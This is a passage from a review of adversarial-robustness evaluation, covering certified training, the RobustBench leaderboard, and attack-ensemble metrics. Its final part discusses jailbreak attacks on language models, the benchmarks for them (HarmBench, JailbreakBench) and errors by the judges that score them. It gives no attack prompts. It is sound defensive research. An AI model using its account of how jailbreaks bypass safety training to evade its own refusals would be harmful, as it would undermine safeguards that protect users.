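where τ sets how much the IBP loss counts. SABR applies IBP only to a small region around an attacked image, TAPS uses it for the first part of the network and PGD for the rest, and STAPS combines the two. CROWN-IBP computes tighter bounds on the final output.

Mao and colleagues put all six into one codebase with the same network and verifier (the program that searches for proofs), and tuned the settings of each. They also corrected a fault in batch normalisation, a layer that rescales its inputs using averages over a batch of images. Some earlier implementations had let those averages change several times within a single training step. The table gives certified accuracy on MNIST at a budget of 0.3, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

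| Method | Published | Retuned, one seed | Retuned, three seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 93.10% | 93.80% | 93.82% ± 0.10 |
| CROWN-IBP | 92.98% | 93.90% | 93.84% ± 0.12 |
| SABR | 93.40% | 93.68% | 93.64% ± 0.06 |
| TAPS | 93.62% | 93.95% | 93.90% ± 0.11 |
| STAPS | 93.51% | 93.64% | 93.60% ± 0.05 |
| MTL-IBP | 93.62% | 93.90% | 93.82% ± 0.21 |

In the published figures, the best methods certified 52 more images in 10,000 than IBP. After retuning, the lead was 15 images. Mao and colleagues report that IBP left 8.15% more images uncertified than the best method in the published results, and 2.48% more after retuning. The lead is smaller still in their three-seed averages, which appear in an appendix. TAPS is ahead of IBP by 0.08 points, less than either method's standard deviation. MTL-IBP ties with IBP, and SABR and STAPS fall behind it.

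Most of IBP's improvement seems to come from tuning. With the published settings, the new code reached 93.18%, only 0.08 points above the published result, and tuning added another 0.62 points. Mao and colleagues warn that this split between code and tuning doesn't apply to other cases, because some of the code corrections make new settings possible.

The newer methods do help in other settings. The next table gives MTL-IBP's lead over IBP in certified accuracy for all five combinations of dataset and budget, using three-seed averages for the retuned networks.

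| Dataset and budget | Published lead | Lead after retuning |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.43 points | 0.06 points |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.52 points | 0.00 points |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 10.39 points | 8.68 points |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.47 points | 0.24 points |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 8.22 points | 7.62 points |

All five leads shrank, but two remain large. At small budgets on harder images, IBP restricts the network far more than necessary, and loosening the restriction brings a real gain. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, MTL-IBP certifies hardly any more images than IBP, but its clean accuracy is 53.72%, compared with 48.74% for IBP.

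Retuning also changed the ranking of some methods. In the published Tiny ImageNet results, CROWN-IBP certified 17.93% of images and SABR 20.46%. After retuning, CROWN-IBP reached 21.69% and SABR 21.14%, averaged over three seeds. A paper that reused CROWN-IBP's published figure would have compared its own method with a weak baseline.

Authors often copy figures from earlier papers because training and certifying a network takes so long. This is risky because certified accuracy depends on the verifier. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the simplest verifier proved 0.62% of images safe for the MTL-IBP network, a stronger one proved 23.31% for the same network, and the strongest, which searches for up to 1,000 seconds per image, proved 64.41%. A weak verifier understates robustness, whereas a weak attack overstates it, and copied figures often come from a different verifier or time limit.

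The published figures were also the best of three seeds. If results across seeds follow a bell curve, the best of three averages about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. For IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where Mao and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 0.68, that adds nearly 0.6 points. Their main table uses one fixed seed for every method, which removes this bias, but a single run can still land above or below a method's average by chance.

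They appear to have guided their tuning with the same images on which they report certified accuracy, so all the retuned figures may be slightly too high. Methods with more settings also had more chances to score well by luck. MTL-IBP, for example, has a mixing weight to tune that IBP lacks. This bias would favour the newer methods, so it can't explain why their leads shrank.

### A budget for a fair test

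To estimate how much computation a fair comparison would need, suppose an author wants to compare a new robustness regulariser with four baselines on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18. The author tries 12 combinations of settings for each method, from three values of weight decay and four penalty weights. Plain adversarial training has no penalty weight, so the author tries four learning rates instead.

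Training every combination with five seeds would take 5 × 12 × 5 = 300 runs. At the 7,027 seconds that Pan and Yao measured for adversarial training with weight averaging, that is about 24 days on one graphics processor. Splitting the work into two stages is much cheaper:

1. Train each method once at all 12 settings and choose the best setting on held-out images, using an attack stronger than 10-step PGD.
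2. Train each method at its chosen setting with five new seeds, and run AutoAttack once on the test images.

$$5\times 12\times 1\;+\;5\times 1\times 5\;=\;85\ \text{runs}$$

This takes about seven days of training on one processor, plus the time for the attacks. The second stage needs new seeds because the winning run in the first stage probably won partly by luck. The 1,000 held-out images that Rice and colleagues used are enough to detect the large effects of weight decay, but not to separate settings that differ by half a point. A robust accuracy near 50% measured on 1,000 images has a standard error of about 1.6 points, though comparing settings on the same images reduces the error in their difference.

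The number of seeds determines how small a gain the author can claim. Gowal and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.25 points among ten adversarially trained networks. If both methods vary by that much, the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of

$$0.25\times\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{5}}\approx 0.16\ \text{points}$$

A gain of one point would then be clear, and a gain of about 0.3 points would be just large enough to take seriously. Confirming a gain of 0.1 points by the same standard would take about 50 seeds per method. If a method sometimes collapses, as ELLE did, the author should report every run, because the average will not be close to the result of any of them.

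Certified training takes much more compute. For MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Mao and colleagues report about 10 hours of training and 75 hours of certification. At that rate, 85 runs would take one processor about ten months. Certifying only a tenth of the images during the first stage would cut this to a little over four months.

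## RobustBench and the limits of a fixed attack suite

Retraining every method takes days or months of computing, but re-testing a finished network takes far less. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers that grew out of AutoAttack's ranking, re-tests networks from a large part of the field. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes the ranking's design, and a later version of the paper reports more than 120 evaluations and a library of over 80 networks that anyone can download. RobustBench can't correct for unequal training settings because it doesn't control how people train their networks.

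### Which networks may enter

The main rankings cover CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, each with a fixed perturbation budget. A new entry needs a public paper and a copy of the trained network, which the organisers test themselves. They may list a self-reported AutoAttack score, but they mark it as unverified and can remove it if they don't receive the network.

RobustBench excludes three kinds of network:

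- Networks whose gradient with respect to the input is generally zero, for example because they start by rounding the pixel values. Black-box attacks usually do worse on these than gradient attacks do elsewhere, and BPDA needs a hand-chosen replacement for the rounding step.
- Networks that use randomness when they classify. EOT isn't always enough to attack them, and the same image may be right on one run and wrong on the next, so robust accuracy needs a new definition.
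- Networks that solve an optimisation problem for every image they classify. Computing a gradient through that loop is difficult or very expensive, and attackers usually need a hand-made loss.

Croce and colleagues argue that no standard test works reliably across the defences RobustBench excludes, and that most of these defences make attacks harder without adding much robustness. They accept that the exclusions may bias the ranking and say they'll lift them if a reliable test appears. Tramèr's group broke thirteen defences with attacks designed by hand. Two of them, Mixup inference and ME-Net, were ineligible for RobustBench because they use randomness, but a third, k-Winners-Take-All, was eligible and was included.

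### How a stronger attack replaces the suite's figure

The four attacks in AutoAttack run one after another, each only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. RobustBench lists the resulting score in one column and the best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest figure from any evaluation, in another. Anyone can submit a result from a stronger attack. In late 2020, the RobustBench website had only one column, with a note wherever a paper's own figure had replaced AutoAttack's. For instance, it listed the LLR network of Qin and colleagues with the paper's 52.81% instead of AutoAttack's 52.84%.

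Most corrections near the top of the leaderboard have been similarly small. The three leading CIFAR-10 networks in 2021 lost 0.02, 0.01 and 0.06 points under their authors' own stronger evaluations.

When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack on the k-Winners-Take-All network with 30 random restarts instead of one, the network's robust accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. They then added a warning to AutoAttack that appears whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the white-box attacks have finished. When they published the paper, this network was the only entry with a warning.

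### What the leaders owe to size and synthetic data

Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench* is a copy of the project's tables, with entries up to 2024. These are the leaders:

| Ranking | Budget | Leading network | Date | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | February 2023 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
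| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 2023 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 4/255 | Swin-L | December 2023 | 78.62% | 59.68% |

The numbers in a WideResNet's name give its depth in layers and its width relative to a standard network. The ImageNet evaluation uses 5,000 images, so the leader is only six images ahead of the runner-up, which scores 59.56%.

On CIFAR-10, the leader is 20.6 points ahead of the released TRADES network from 2019. Three networks in between give a rough idea of where the gain came from:

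| Year | Network | Training images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | WideResNet-34-10 (TRADES) | CIFAR-10 | 53.08% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-10 | 57.14% |
| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-10 and generated images | 66.10% |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-10 and images from a better generator | 70.69% |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | CIFAR-10 and a much larger generated set | 73.71% |

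Between 2020 and 2023, robust accuracy rose by 13.6 points with the same architecture. Generated images probably account for most of this, though other training details also changed. Comparisons within individual papers also suggest that training data matters more than network size. Gowal and colleagues' network gained 8.7 points from extra real images. Moving from a WideResNet-28-10 to a 70-16 added 3.4 points in the 2023 paper, and moving from an 82-8 to a 94-16 added 2.1 in the 2024 paper.

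A better loss seems to matter much less. A network trained with a redesigned divergence loss scores 67.73% at the 28-10 size, compared with 67.31% for the 2023 paper's network. Even if the loss explains the whole difference, it adds only 0.42 percentage points.

The leading entry was trained on a very large amount of data. According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026), the largest CIFAR-10 training runs use 300 million different images, 6,000 times as many as the original training set, and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Someone choosing a regulariser should therefore compare only entries with the same architecture and training data, and even these may differ in weight decay and early stopping.

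The ranking also makes it hard to see how much clean accuracy is lost in making a network robust. The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet tables each include one ordinarily trained network, so *VanillaBench* (2026) slightly overstates the problem when it criticises RobustBench for leaving such networks out. But the ImageNet one is a ResNet-50 with 76.52% clean accuracy, and the robust Swin-L is more accurate only because it has a better architecture. *VanillaBench* finds that recent robust networks have closed some of the gap in clean accuracy with ordinary networks, though a substantial gap remains, especially on CIFAR-100.

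### The case for a fixed suite

RobustBench's organisers run the same attacks with the same settings on every network. A defence's developers don't choose or tune the attacks, and they can't attribute a poor result to a rival's choice of step size.

The test also takes less computation than an adaptive attack. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) tested 30 networks under ℓ∞ and found that AutoAttack used an average of 183 to 6,691 queries (forward and backward passes) per image, depending on the network. The hand-built attack on k-Winners-Take-All needed about two million evaluations.

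RobustML, an earlier website, tried to rank defences using only adaptive attacks. It collected claims about defences and invited outsiders to break them. Croce and colleagues say that too few outsiders did, so the site never gave an up-to-date picture of the field. A fixed suite at least gives every entry a score, and people can then focus on the entries that look suspicious.

The library of networks also helps researchers test new attacks. They used to test them on the CIFAR-10 networks of Mądry and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues. On the Mądry network, the best and second-best known attacks were only 0.03 points apart, so a new attack could hardly stand out, and its settings might suit that network and few others.

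### Overfitting to the suite and unusual architectures

Once researchers know the test, they can choose settings and checkpoints that do well on it, or accidentally arrive at a design that defeats its four attacks. The Square Attack warning is meant to catch the second case, but it can miss some instances.

Habibi and colleagues built a network, without adversarial training, from units that behave like coupled oscillators and synchronise their neighbours. Under the version of AutoAttack for randomised networks, it kept 76.63% accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over five trained copies, which is higher than any entry in the ranking. Its accuracy under Square Attack was 81.81%, so the white-box attacks were stronger than the black-box one, as they should be. When they tested the network on adversarial examples made with PGD for an ordinary ResNet-50, its accuracy fell to 70.59%.

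The suite must therefore have missed adversarial examples for at least 6% of the images, and counting an image as robust only if it withstands every attack would probably bring robust accuracy below 70.59%. Habibi and colleagues report this and expect stronger adaptive attacks to lower robust accuracy further. The robustness also depends on a narrow choice of settings. Doubling each oscillator's dimension from two to four reduced robust accuracy to 0.03%.

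RobustBench wouldn't admit this network, because its oscillators start from random states. Excluding it protects the ranking but doesn't show whether the idea works, and it leaves the most unusual defences without a standard test. Ordinary networks trained with some form of adversarial training still fill the top of the ranking. They show much less sign of overfitting, since stronger attacks have moved the leading scores by hundredths of a point.

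### How far the result is from the worst case

AutoAttack gives no hint of how far its figure lies above the true robust accuracy.

Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, suggest comparing each attack with the best result that a large collection of attacks can achieve together. They collected 102 implementations of 20 attacks and gave them all the same limit on queries. Their software sits between the attack and the network, counts every pass, stops the attack when it reaches the limit and keeps the best adversarial example, whereas many implementations return the last one, which may be worse. They found five programming errors. They also found that different implementations of the same attack could give very different results, so a paper that reports robustness to a named attack should also name the implementation it used.

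Scionis and colleagues adapt this measure of attacks to test defences. They use attacks that, like FAB, look for the smallest change that fools the network. They then use the distances these attacks find to draw a robustness curve, which plots robust accuracy against the budget. The curve starts at the clean accuracy and falls to zero. A RobustBench score is one point on such a curve.

For each image, they then take the smallest distance that any attack in the pool has found. The curve based on these distances is the attack frontier. The attack optimality index (AOI), which they take over from AttackBench, says how close a single attack comes to it:

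$$\mathrm{AOI}(a)=\frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_{\min}-A_a}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_{\min}-A_*}$$

Here $\rho(0)$ is the clean accuracy and $\varepsilon_{\min}$ is the smallest budget at which the frontier reaches zero. $A_a$ and $A_*$ are the areas under the attack's curve and under the frontier, both measured up to $\varepsilon_{\min}$. If an attack never succeeded, its curve would stay flat and the area under it would be the rectangle $\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_{\min}$. The index is the area that one attack removes from this rectangle, divided by the area that the whole pool removes.

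Suppose a network classifies four images correctly and the pool contains two attacks. The table gives the smallest successful change that each attack finds, in units of 1/255.

| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Area up to a budget of 8 | 5.25 | 6 | 5 |

If the network classifies every image correctly before the attack, the area equals the average distance, with distances above 8 counted as 8. The rectangle has an area of 8, so attack A has an index of (8 − 5.25)/(8 − 5) = 0.92 and attack B has an index of (8 − 6)/(8 − 5) = 0.67. At a budget of 5, both attacks leave 50% robust accuracy, so they would look equal in a test at that budget alone. Running both and keeping the better result for each image gives an index of 1.

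That perfect score means only that nothing in the pool did better. If someone adds a third attack that finds changes of 1, 3, 5 and 7, the frontier moves and the index for A and B together drops to 0.75, although neither attack has changed. Every figure in *Adversarial Frontiers* depends on the pool in the same way. An ensemble with an index of 99% nearly matches its pool, but the whole pool could still be far from the true worst case.

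### Dividing a budget of queries among attacks

Running the whole pool on every network would take too long, so Scionis and colleagues build smaller ensembles with a greedy procedure:

1. Start with no attacks.
2. For every attack, work out how much the average AOI over a set of training networks would rise if that attack got more queries.
3. Divide each rise by the number of extra queries, and make the change with the highest value.
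4. Repeat until the budget runs out or nothing helps.

For example, if 200 queries for one attack would raise the index by 0.6 and 100 queries for another would raise it by 0.4, the 100-query attack goes first because it adds 0.004 per query and the other adds 0.003.

They did this for budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. Each larger ensemble contains the smaller one, so an evaluator can stop early or continue from the last run. Their smallest ℓ∞ ensemble uses 2,400 of its 4,000 queries on a version of APGD with the DLR loss. They adapted APGD to look for small changes to each image. It reduces the allowed change after a success and increases it after a failure.

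Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) had used a similar procedure earlier, at a single budget, in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*. They built each ensemble by repeatedly adding the attack that broke the most additional images per iteration. They proved that the result breaks at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, as many images as the best possible ensemble from the same candidates with the same number of iterations. The proof covers only the network used to build the ensemble, but the ensembles also worked well on other networks. Liu, Peng and Tang built one for ℓ∞ and one for ℓ2, each on a single CIFAR-10 network, and ran them on 45 leading RobustBench defences. In 29 cases they got a lower robust accuracy than the best known figure, so those figures had been at least slightly too high.

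### The comparison with AutoAttack on 13 networks

Scionis and colleagues built their ensembles on 17 networks and tested them on 13 others, eight for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet, using 1,000 images for each. The table compares the 12,000-query ensembles with AutoAttack. The reference budget is the usual one for AutoAttack, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values.

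| Norm | As strong or stronger over the whole curve | As strong or stronger at the reference budget | Average robust accuracy compared with AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

The ensembles were clearly stronger under ℓ2. They reduced one ImageNet network's accuracy to 15.5%, compared with 20.3% for AutoAttack. But none of the 13 networks had been trained against ℓ2 attacks, and RobustBench tests networks only under the kind of attack they were trained against. Four of the other 17 were CIFAR-10 networks trained against ℓ2 attacks, and on those AutoAttack and the ensemble differed by at most one image in 1,000. Under ℓ∞, AutoAttack was slightly stronger on average. The comparison therefore gives little reason to distrust RobustBench's published scores,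 but it is a good reason not to rely on AutoAttack for a norm that the network was never trained against.

The whole-curve column may slightly understate AutoAttack's strength. AutoAttack tests only one budget at a time, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets and joined the points with straight lines. Wherever the real curve falls below such a line, AutoAttack looks weaker than it is. Even a small error could affect the comparison under ℓ∞, where the gaps between the methods are mostly well below one percentage point.

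The new pool also lacks a black-box attack. Scionis and colleagues say this means it can't faithfully test defences that mask their gradients. Anyone who replaces AutoAttack with these ensembles loses the check for gradient masking that Square Attack provides. The researchers could add black-box attacks to the pool, but haven't yet.

### One budget and one norm

A ranking at one perturbation budget can mislead if the robustness curves cross, since a network that is ahead at 8/255 may be behind at 12/255. Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack across ten budgets to see how often the order changes. Under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking, and under ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet defences moved by at least two.

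Those numbers overstate the problem. At a very small perturbation budget, the ranking is nearly the same as the ranking by clean accuracy, and at a very large one, most networks have close to zero accuracy, so a handful of images decides the order. It matters more whether the usual budget gives a different ranking from the curve as a whole.

To rank networks by the whole curve, Scionis and colleagues define a defence frontier from the largest distance that any network withstands on each image, as measured by the ensemble. The defence optimality index (DOI) is the area under a network's curve divided by the area under this frontier. If network P fails on two images at distances of 2 and 10, and network Q fails at 6 and 4, the frontier is 6 and 10. The averages are 6 for P, 5 for Q and 8 for the frontier, so P scores 0.75 and Q scores 0.625.

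For CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, DOI ranks networks almost the same way as AutoAttack at 8/255. Ignoring ties, only five of the 20 networks change rank, and none moves more than two places. Under ℓ2, the choice of measure matters a lot. A network trained against ℓ1 attacks ranks 14th at the usual budget of 0.5 but third by DOI, because its accuracy falls more slowly as the budget grows. On ImageNet under ℓ∞, the network that leads by a tenth of a point at 4/255 ranks fourth by DOI.

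The DOI, however, is the area under a curve, which is an average distance, so a few images that withstand very large changes can raise a network's score, even though such changes may alter what the picture shows. RobustBench uses budgets at which a person should still see the same object. If an application has a realistic limit on what an attacker can change, accuracy at that limit is more useful to its designers than an average over all limits. If it has no such limit, the full curve is safer to use than either number.

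Scionis and colleagues suggest using the curves to save computation. If a new defence's curve after 4,000 queries is below an established defence's curve after 12,000, the evaluator can reject the new one, since more queries can only lower its curve. This is a sensible filter, but it doesn't prove the new defence is worse, because the established defence's curve is also an upper bound and an attack from outside the pool might lower it much further.

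The choice of norm matters more than the choice of budget. The network that ranks first by DOI under ℓ∞ is 14th of 20 under ℓ1, 16th under ℓ2 and 13th under ℓ0, a norm RobustBench doesn't cover that counts how many pixels the attacker changes. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 66.5% for ℓ∞ but only 9.1% for ℓ1 at a budget of 12, where a network trained against ℓ1 attacks keeps 52.0%. Training against several norms at once helps only partly. One network trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks is second under ℓ0 and third under ℓ1, but 15th under ℓ∞.

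RobustBench keeps a separate ℓ2 ranking, and Croce and colleagues list sparse changes and combinations of norms among possible extensions. Until those are added, a high rank shows robustness to only one kind of input change at one size.

### Threats other than small pixel changes

Croce and colleagues also warn that doing well on their benchmark doesn't make a network safe to deploy, because their tests may not represent the threats it will meet. In an example from RobustBench's documentation, an ordinary network correctly classifies 74.4% of CIFAR-10 images with heavy simulated fog, while three networks trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks correctly classify 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%.

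Fog is an unusually bad case for networks with ℓ∞ training. RobustBench has a separate ranking for common corruptions, which averages over many kinds of noise, blur and weather. The ordinary network scores 73.46% in that ranking, and all three listed networks with ℓ∞ training score higher, with the best at 82.82%. The leader, at 92.78%, comes from a paper on compressing networks. This ranking is the place to start for someone worried about bad weather.

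Random noise is a different threat again, because nobody chooses the worst case. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, compare 229 networks by probabilistic robustness, the probability that a correctly classified image stays correct after a random change within a given limit. These are some of their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and uniform noise:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Still correct, noise up to 0.03 | Still correct, noise up to 0.08 | AutoAttack |
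|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 97.64% | 76.19% | 0.0% |
| With random noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 90.92% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 83.83% | 99.63% | 97.89% | 46.34% |

They conclude that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness "for free" and that there may be little practical need for separate methods. The table doesn't quite support this, because its two noise columns count only images that the network classified correctly without noise. Multiplying by clean accuracy gives the share of all images classified correctly both with and without noise. At 0.03, this share is about 93% for the ordinary network and 84% for the adversarially trained one. At 0.08, the shares are 72% and 82%, but training with random noise gives 86%. The network that scores 0.0% under AutoAttack is therefore the better choice for a camera with a noisy sensor and no attacker.

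Clean logit pairing also scores 49.05% under AutoAttack on the benchmark, the highest in this group of networks, although Mosbach and colleagues had found that the method gives hardly any protection. The two results are for different methods. The benchmark's version pairs each clean image with its own attacked copy instead of another clean image, which makes it much closer to adversarial logit pairing and TRADES.

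## Standard attack suites for language models

RobustBench can rank image classifiers because its users accept the same rules: every model faces the same four attacks under a stated budget, and an attack succeeds if the model predicts the wrong class. Researchers have not agreed on equivalent rules for language models, which answer a written request (a prompt) with text. Most of the research concerns jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to give an answer its developers trained it to refuse. The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets such an answer.

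Shared code and matched settings help with language models, as they did with images. A fixed set of attacks helps less. How answers are judged and how many tries are allowed also add errors that image tests hardly have.

### No budget and no slope

An image attack needs a perturbation budget because the right answer depends on the picture. If an attacker replaces a cat with a dog, "dog" is the correct answer. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a harmful answer from a language model is unacceptable whatever the prompt was, so there is no natural limit on what the attacker may write. Without a limit, researchers cannot draw a robustness curve, and they cannot easily tell whether two papers tested against equally powerful attackers.

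The missing limit also removes a useful check on image attacks, which should always succeed when given an unlimited budget. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) notes that attacks on language models are already unlimited, yet automated ones often failed against models that people could break by hand. A failed attack may therefore mean that the model is robust or that the search was poor, and the success rate alone doesn't show which.

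Searching for attacks is harder for language models than for images because text is discrete. PGD can change a pixel slightly, but an attack on a language model has to replace a whole token, the word or word fragment that the model reads and writes. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ ways to fill 20 positions, and gradients are only a rough guide to which replacement will help. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *Position: LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, count 256,000 forward passes per prompt for one widely used attack at its default settings. AutoAttack needs about 7,800 per image, on a far smaller network.

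Many leading models are also available only through their provider's service, and Rando and colleagues warn that providers can update them without announcing it. Unlike a downloaded RobustBench network, a hosted model may therefore give different outputs next year.

### Extra loss terms for refusing

Some safeguards for language models have much the same form as the robustness regularisers for images. One example comes from Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, who trained a model called R2D2 on prompts that an attack kept updating during training. The loss is

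$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\big(1-f_\theta(t\mid x)\big)-\log f_\theta(t_{\text{refusal}}\mid x)+\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

where $x$ is an attacked prompt, $t$ the compliant text that the attack is trying to produce, $t_{\text{refusal}}$ a fixed refusal, and $f_\theta$ the probability that the model gives to a text. The first term penalises compliance. It is 0.69 if the model gives $t$ a probability of 0.5, and 0.01 if the probability is 0.01. The second term rewards refusing. The third is the ordinary training loss on harmless conversations, which keeps the model useful, much as the clean term does in TRADES.

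The attack used to train R2D2 succeeded against it 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% and 30.2% for two Llama 2 chat models. The Llama models differ from R2D2 in much more than the loss, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of R2D2's extra loss terms. Zephyr 7B is a closer baseline because it starts from the same underlying model and has similar chat training. R2D2 did better than Zephyr under every attack, but the gain was smaller for attacks unlike the training attack. Image networks trained against a single attack had shown the same weakness.

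Papers usually compare such safeguards on a small, fixed set of harmful prompts. Beyer and colleagues found evaluations that used only 40, 50, 100 or 159 prompts, often with little or no explanation of the choice. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 58%. With the same success rate on the 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set, the interval would extend only about one percentage point either side of 50%.

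The prompts may also be poor examples of harm. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examined ten prompts that an earlier study had written to test a ban on political uses. Only one clearly violated the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed. A model should answer the two allowed prompts, but the earlier study would have counted each answer as a successful attack.

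### HarmBench and JailbreakBench

Two benchmarks from 2024 tried to end the use of private test setups. Mazeika and colleagues, who created HarmBench, found at least nine different setups in earlier work, with little overlap in the methods compared. HarmBench provides 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them text only, and a common procedure for testing attacks and defences. It also fixes the length of the models' answers at 512 tokens, because length alone could change the attack success rate by up to 30% under older scoring methods.

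The first results covered 18 attack methods and 33 models, and no attack worked well against every model. Each model also did poorly against at least one attack. Testing a safeguard against a single attack can therefore make it look more robust than it is, if that attack happens to work poorly on the model being tested.

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) has 100 harmful requests, each matched with a harmless one on the same topic. Like clean accuracy, performance on the harmless requests shows whether a model is still useful, since a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. Chao and colleagues standardised the requests, model settings and scoring but not the attacks, because they expected the best attack to differ between defences. Anyone can submit an attack or a defence to the public ranking, which makes the benchmark closer to RobustML than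 to AutoAttack.

The ranking also lists how many queries each attack used. For one defended model, the early entries ranged from an average of 25 queries to 12.8 million. Many papers leave out the query count or report only the setting with the highest success rate.

*AdversariaLLM* (2025), a later toolbox, records queries, running time and arithmetic operations, and a companion package reimplements 13 ways of judging the answers. Such tools matter because small differences in code have large effects on results. When Beyer and colleagues ran one attack on one model with several reasonable choices of prompt formatting, token filtering and numerical precision, the success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. None of these choices changed the attack's central idea or the model's training.

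### Errors by the judge

An adversarial image is easy to check against its label. To decide whether a page of text is harmful, researchers usually rely on a judge, which may be a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier or another language model. If α is the true success rate, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measured rate on one try is

$$(1-\text{FNR})\,\alpha+\text{FPR}\,(1-\alpha)$$

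where FNR is the false negative rate, the share of real successes that the judge misses, and FPR is the false positive rate, the share of failures that it counts as successes. Suppose the true rate is 5%, the judge misses 20% of successes, and it wrongly flags 4% of failures:

$$0.80\times 0.05+0.04\times 0.95=0.040+0.038=7.8\%$$

Almost half of the reported successes are false. The judge's miss rate is five times its false-alarm rate, but the measured success rate is still too high because there are 19 failed attacks for every successful one. A new safeguard that halved the true success rate to 2.5% would lower the measured rate only to 5.9%, and a perfect safeguard would still have a measured rate of 4%.

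Robust accuracy under an attack is an upper bound on a model's true robust accuracy, but an attack success rate scored by a fallible judge isn't a bound in either direction, because the judge can miss successful attacks and count failed ones as successes.

The error rates in the example are not pessimistic. Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority vote of three experts on 300 prompts and responses:

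| Judge | Agreement with experts | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of refusal phrases | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
| HarmBench's classifier | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Llama-3-70B | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |

With the error rates of the best judge here, a true success rate of 5% would come out as 15.7%.

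A judge's error rates vary between models, which can distort rankings. If they were the same for every model, the measured gaps would shrink but the order would hold. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models have a true success rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the measured rates are 60% and 46% because the judge makes more false positives on one model and more false negatives on the other. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing the style of the answers could raise a judge's false negative rate by up to 24 points. A safeguard that changes how a model writes could therefore look better or worse without changing which requests the model complies with.

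In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) compared eight attacks on three open models, using 50 requests. One attack had a success rate of 96.0% when they searched the answers for refusal phrases, which ranked it first, and 2.7% when a language model scored the answers, which ranked it last. On one of the models, 31 of the 50 selected answers merely restated the request, with no refusal phrase and no help. The 96.0% is clearly wrong, but the 2.7% may be wrong too, because Nguyen and colleagues didn't check the language model's scores against human labels.

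*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked judges against human labels on 6,642 answers from five attacks on four models, a much larger check than JailbreakBench's. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four common judges were only slightly better than chance. Combining them didn't solve the problem, because they sometimes all made the same mistake. In one comparison, the attack with the highest success rate had the lowest after a correction for false positives.

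The title overstates the result somewhat. The labellers saw only answers that another judge had flagged as harmful, so the sample left out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. The study is better evidence about how many claimed successes are real. It counted 1,437 harmful answers and 5,205 harmless ones, so about 78% of the flagged answers would be false alarms. The paper prints the two percentages the other way round, but it also reports that the most harmless ratings were the most common, which fits the counts.

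Beyer and colleagues recommend checking about 100 answers by hand for every new attack or defence. That is enough to catch a judge that has stopped working, but too few to correct a success rate of 5%, because a judge with a 4% false positive rate could easily make as few as two errors or as many as seven on 100 harmless answers.

### How many tries count as one attack

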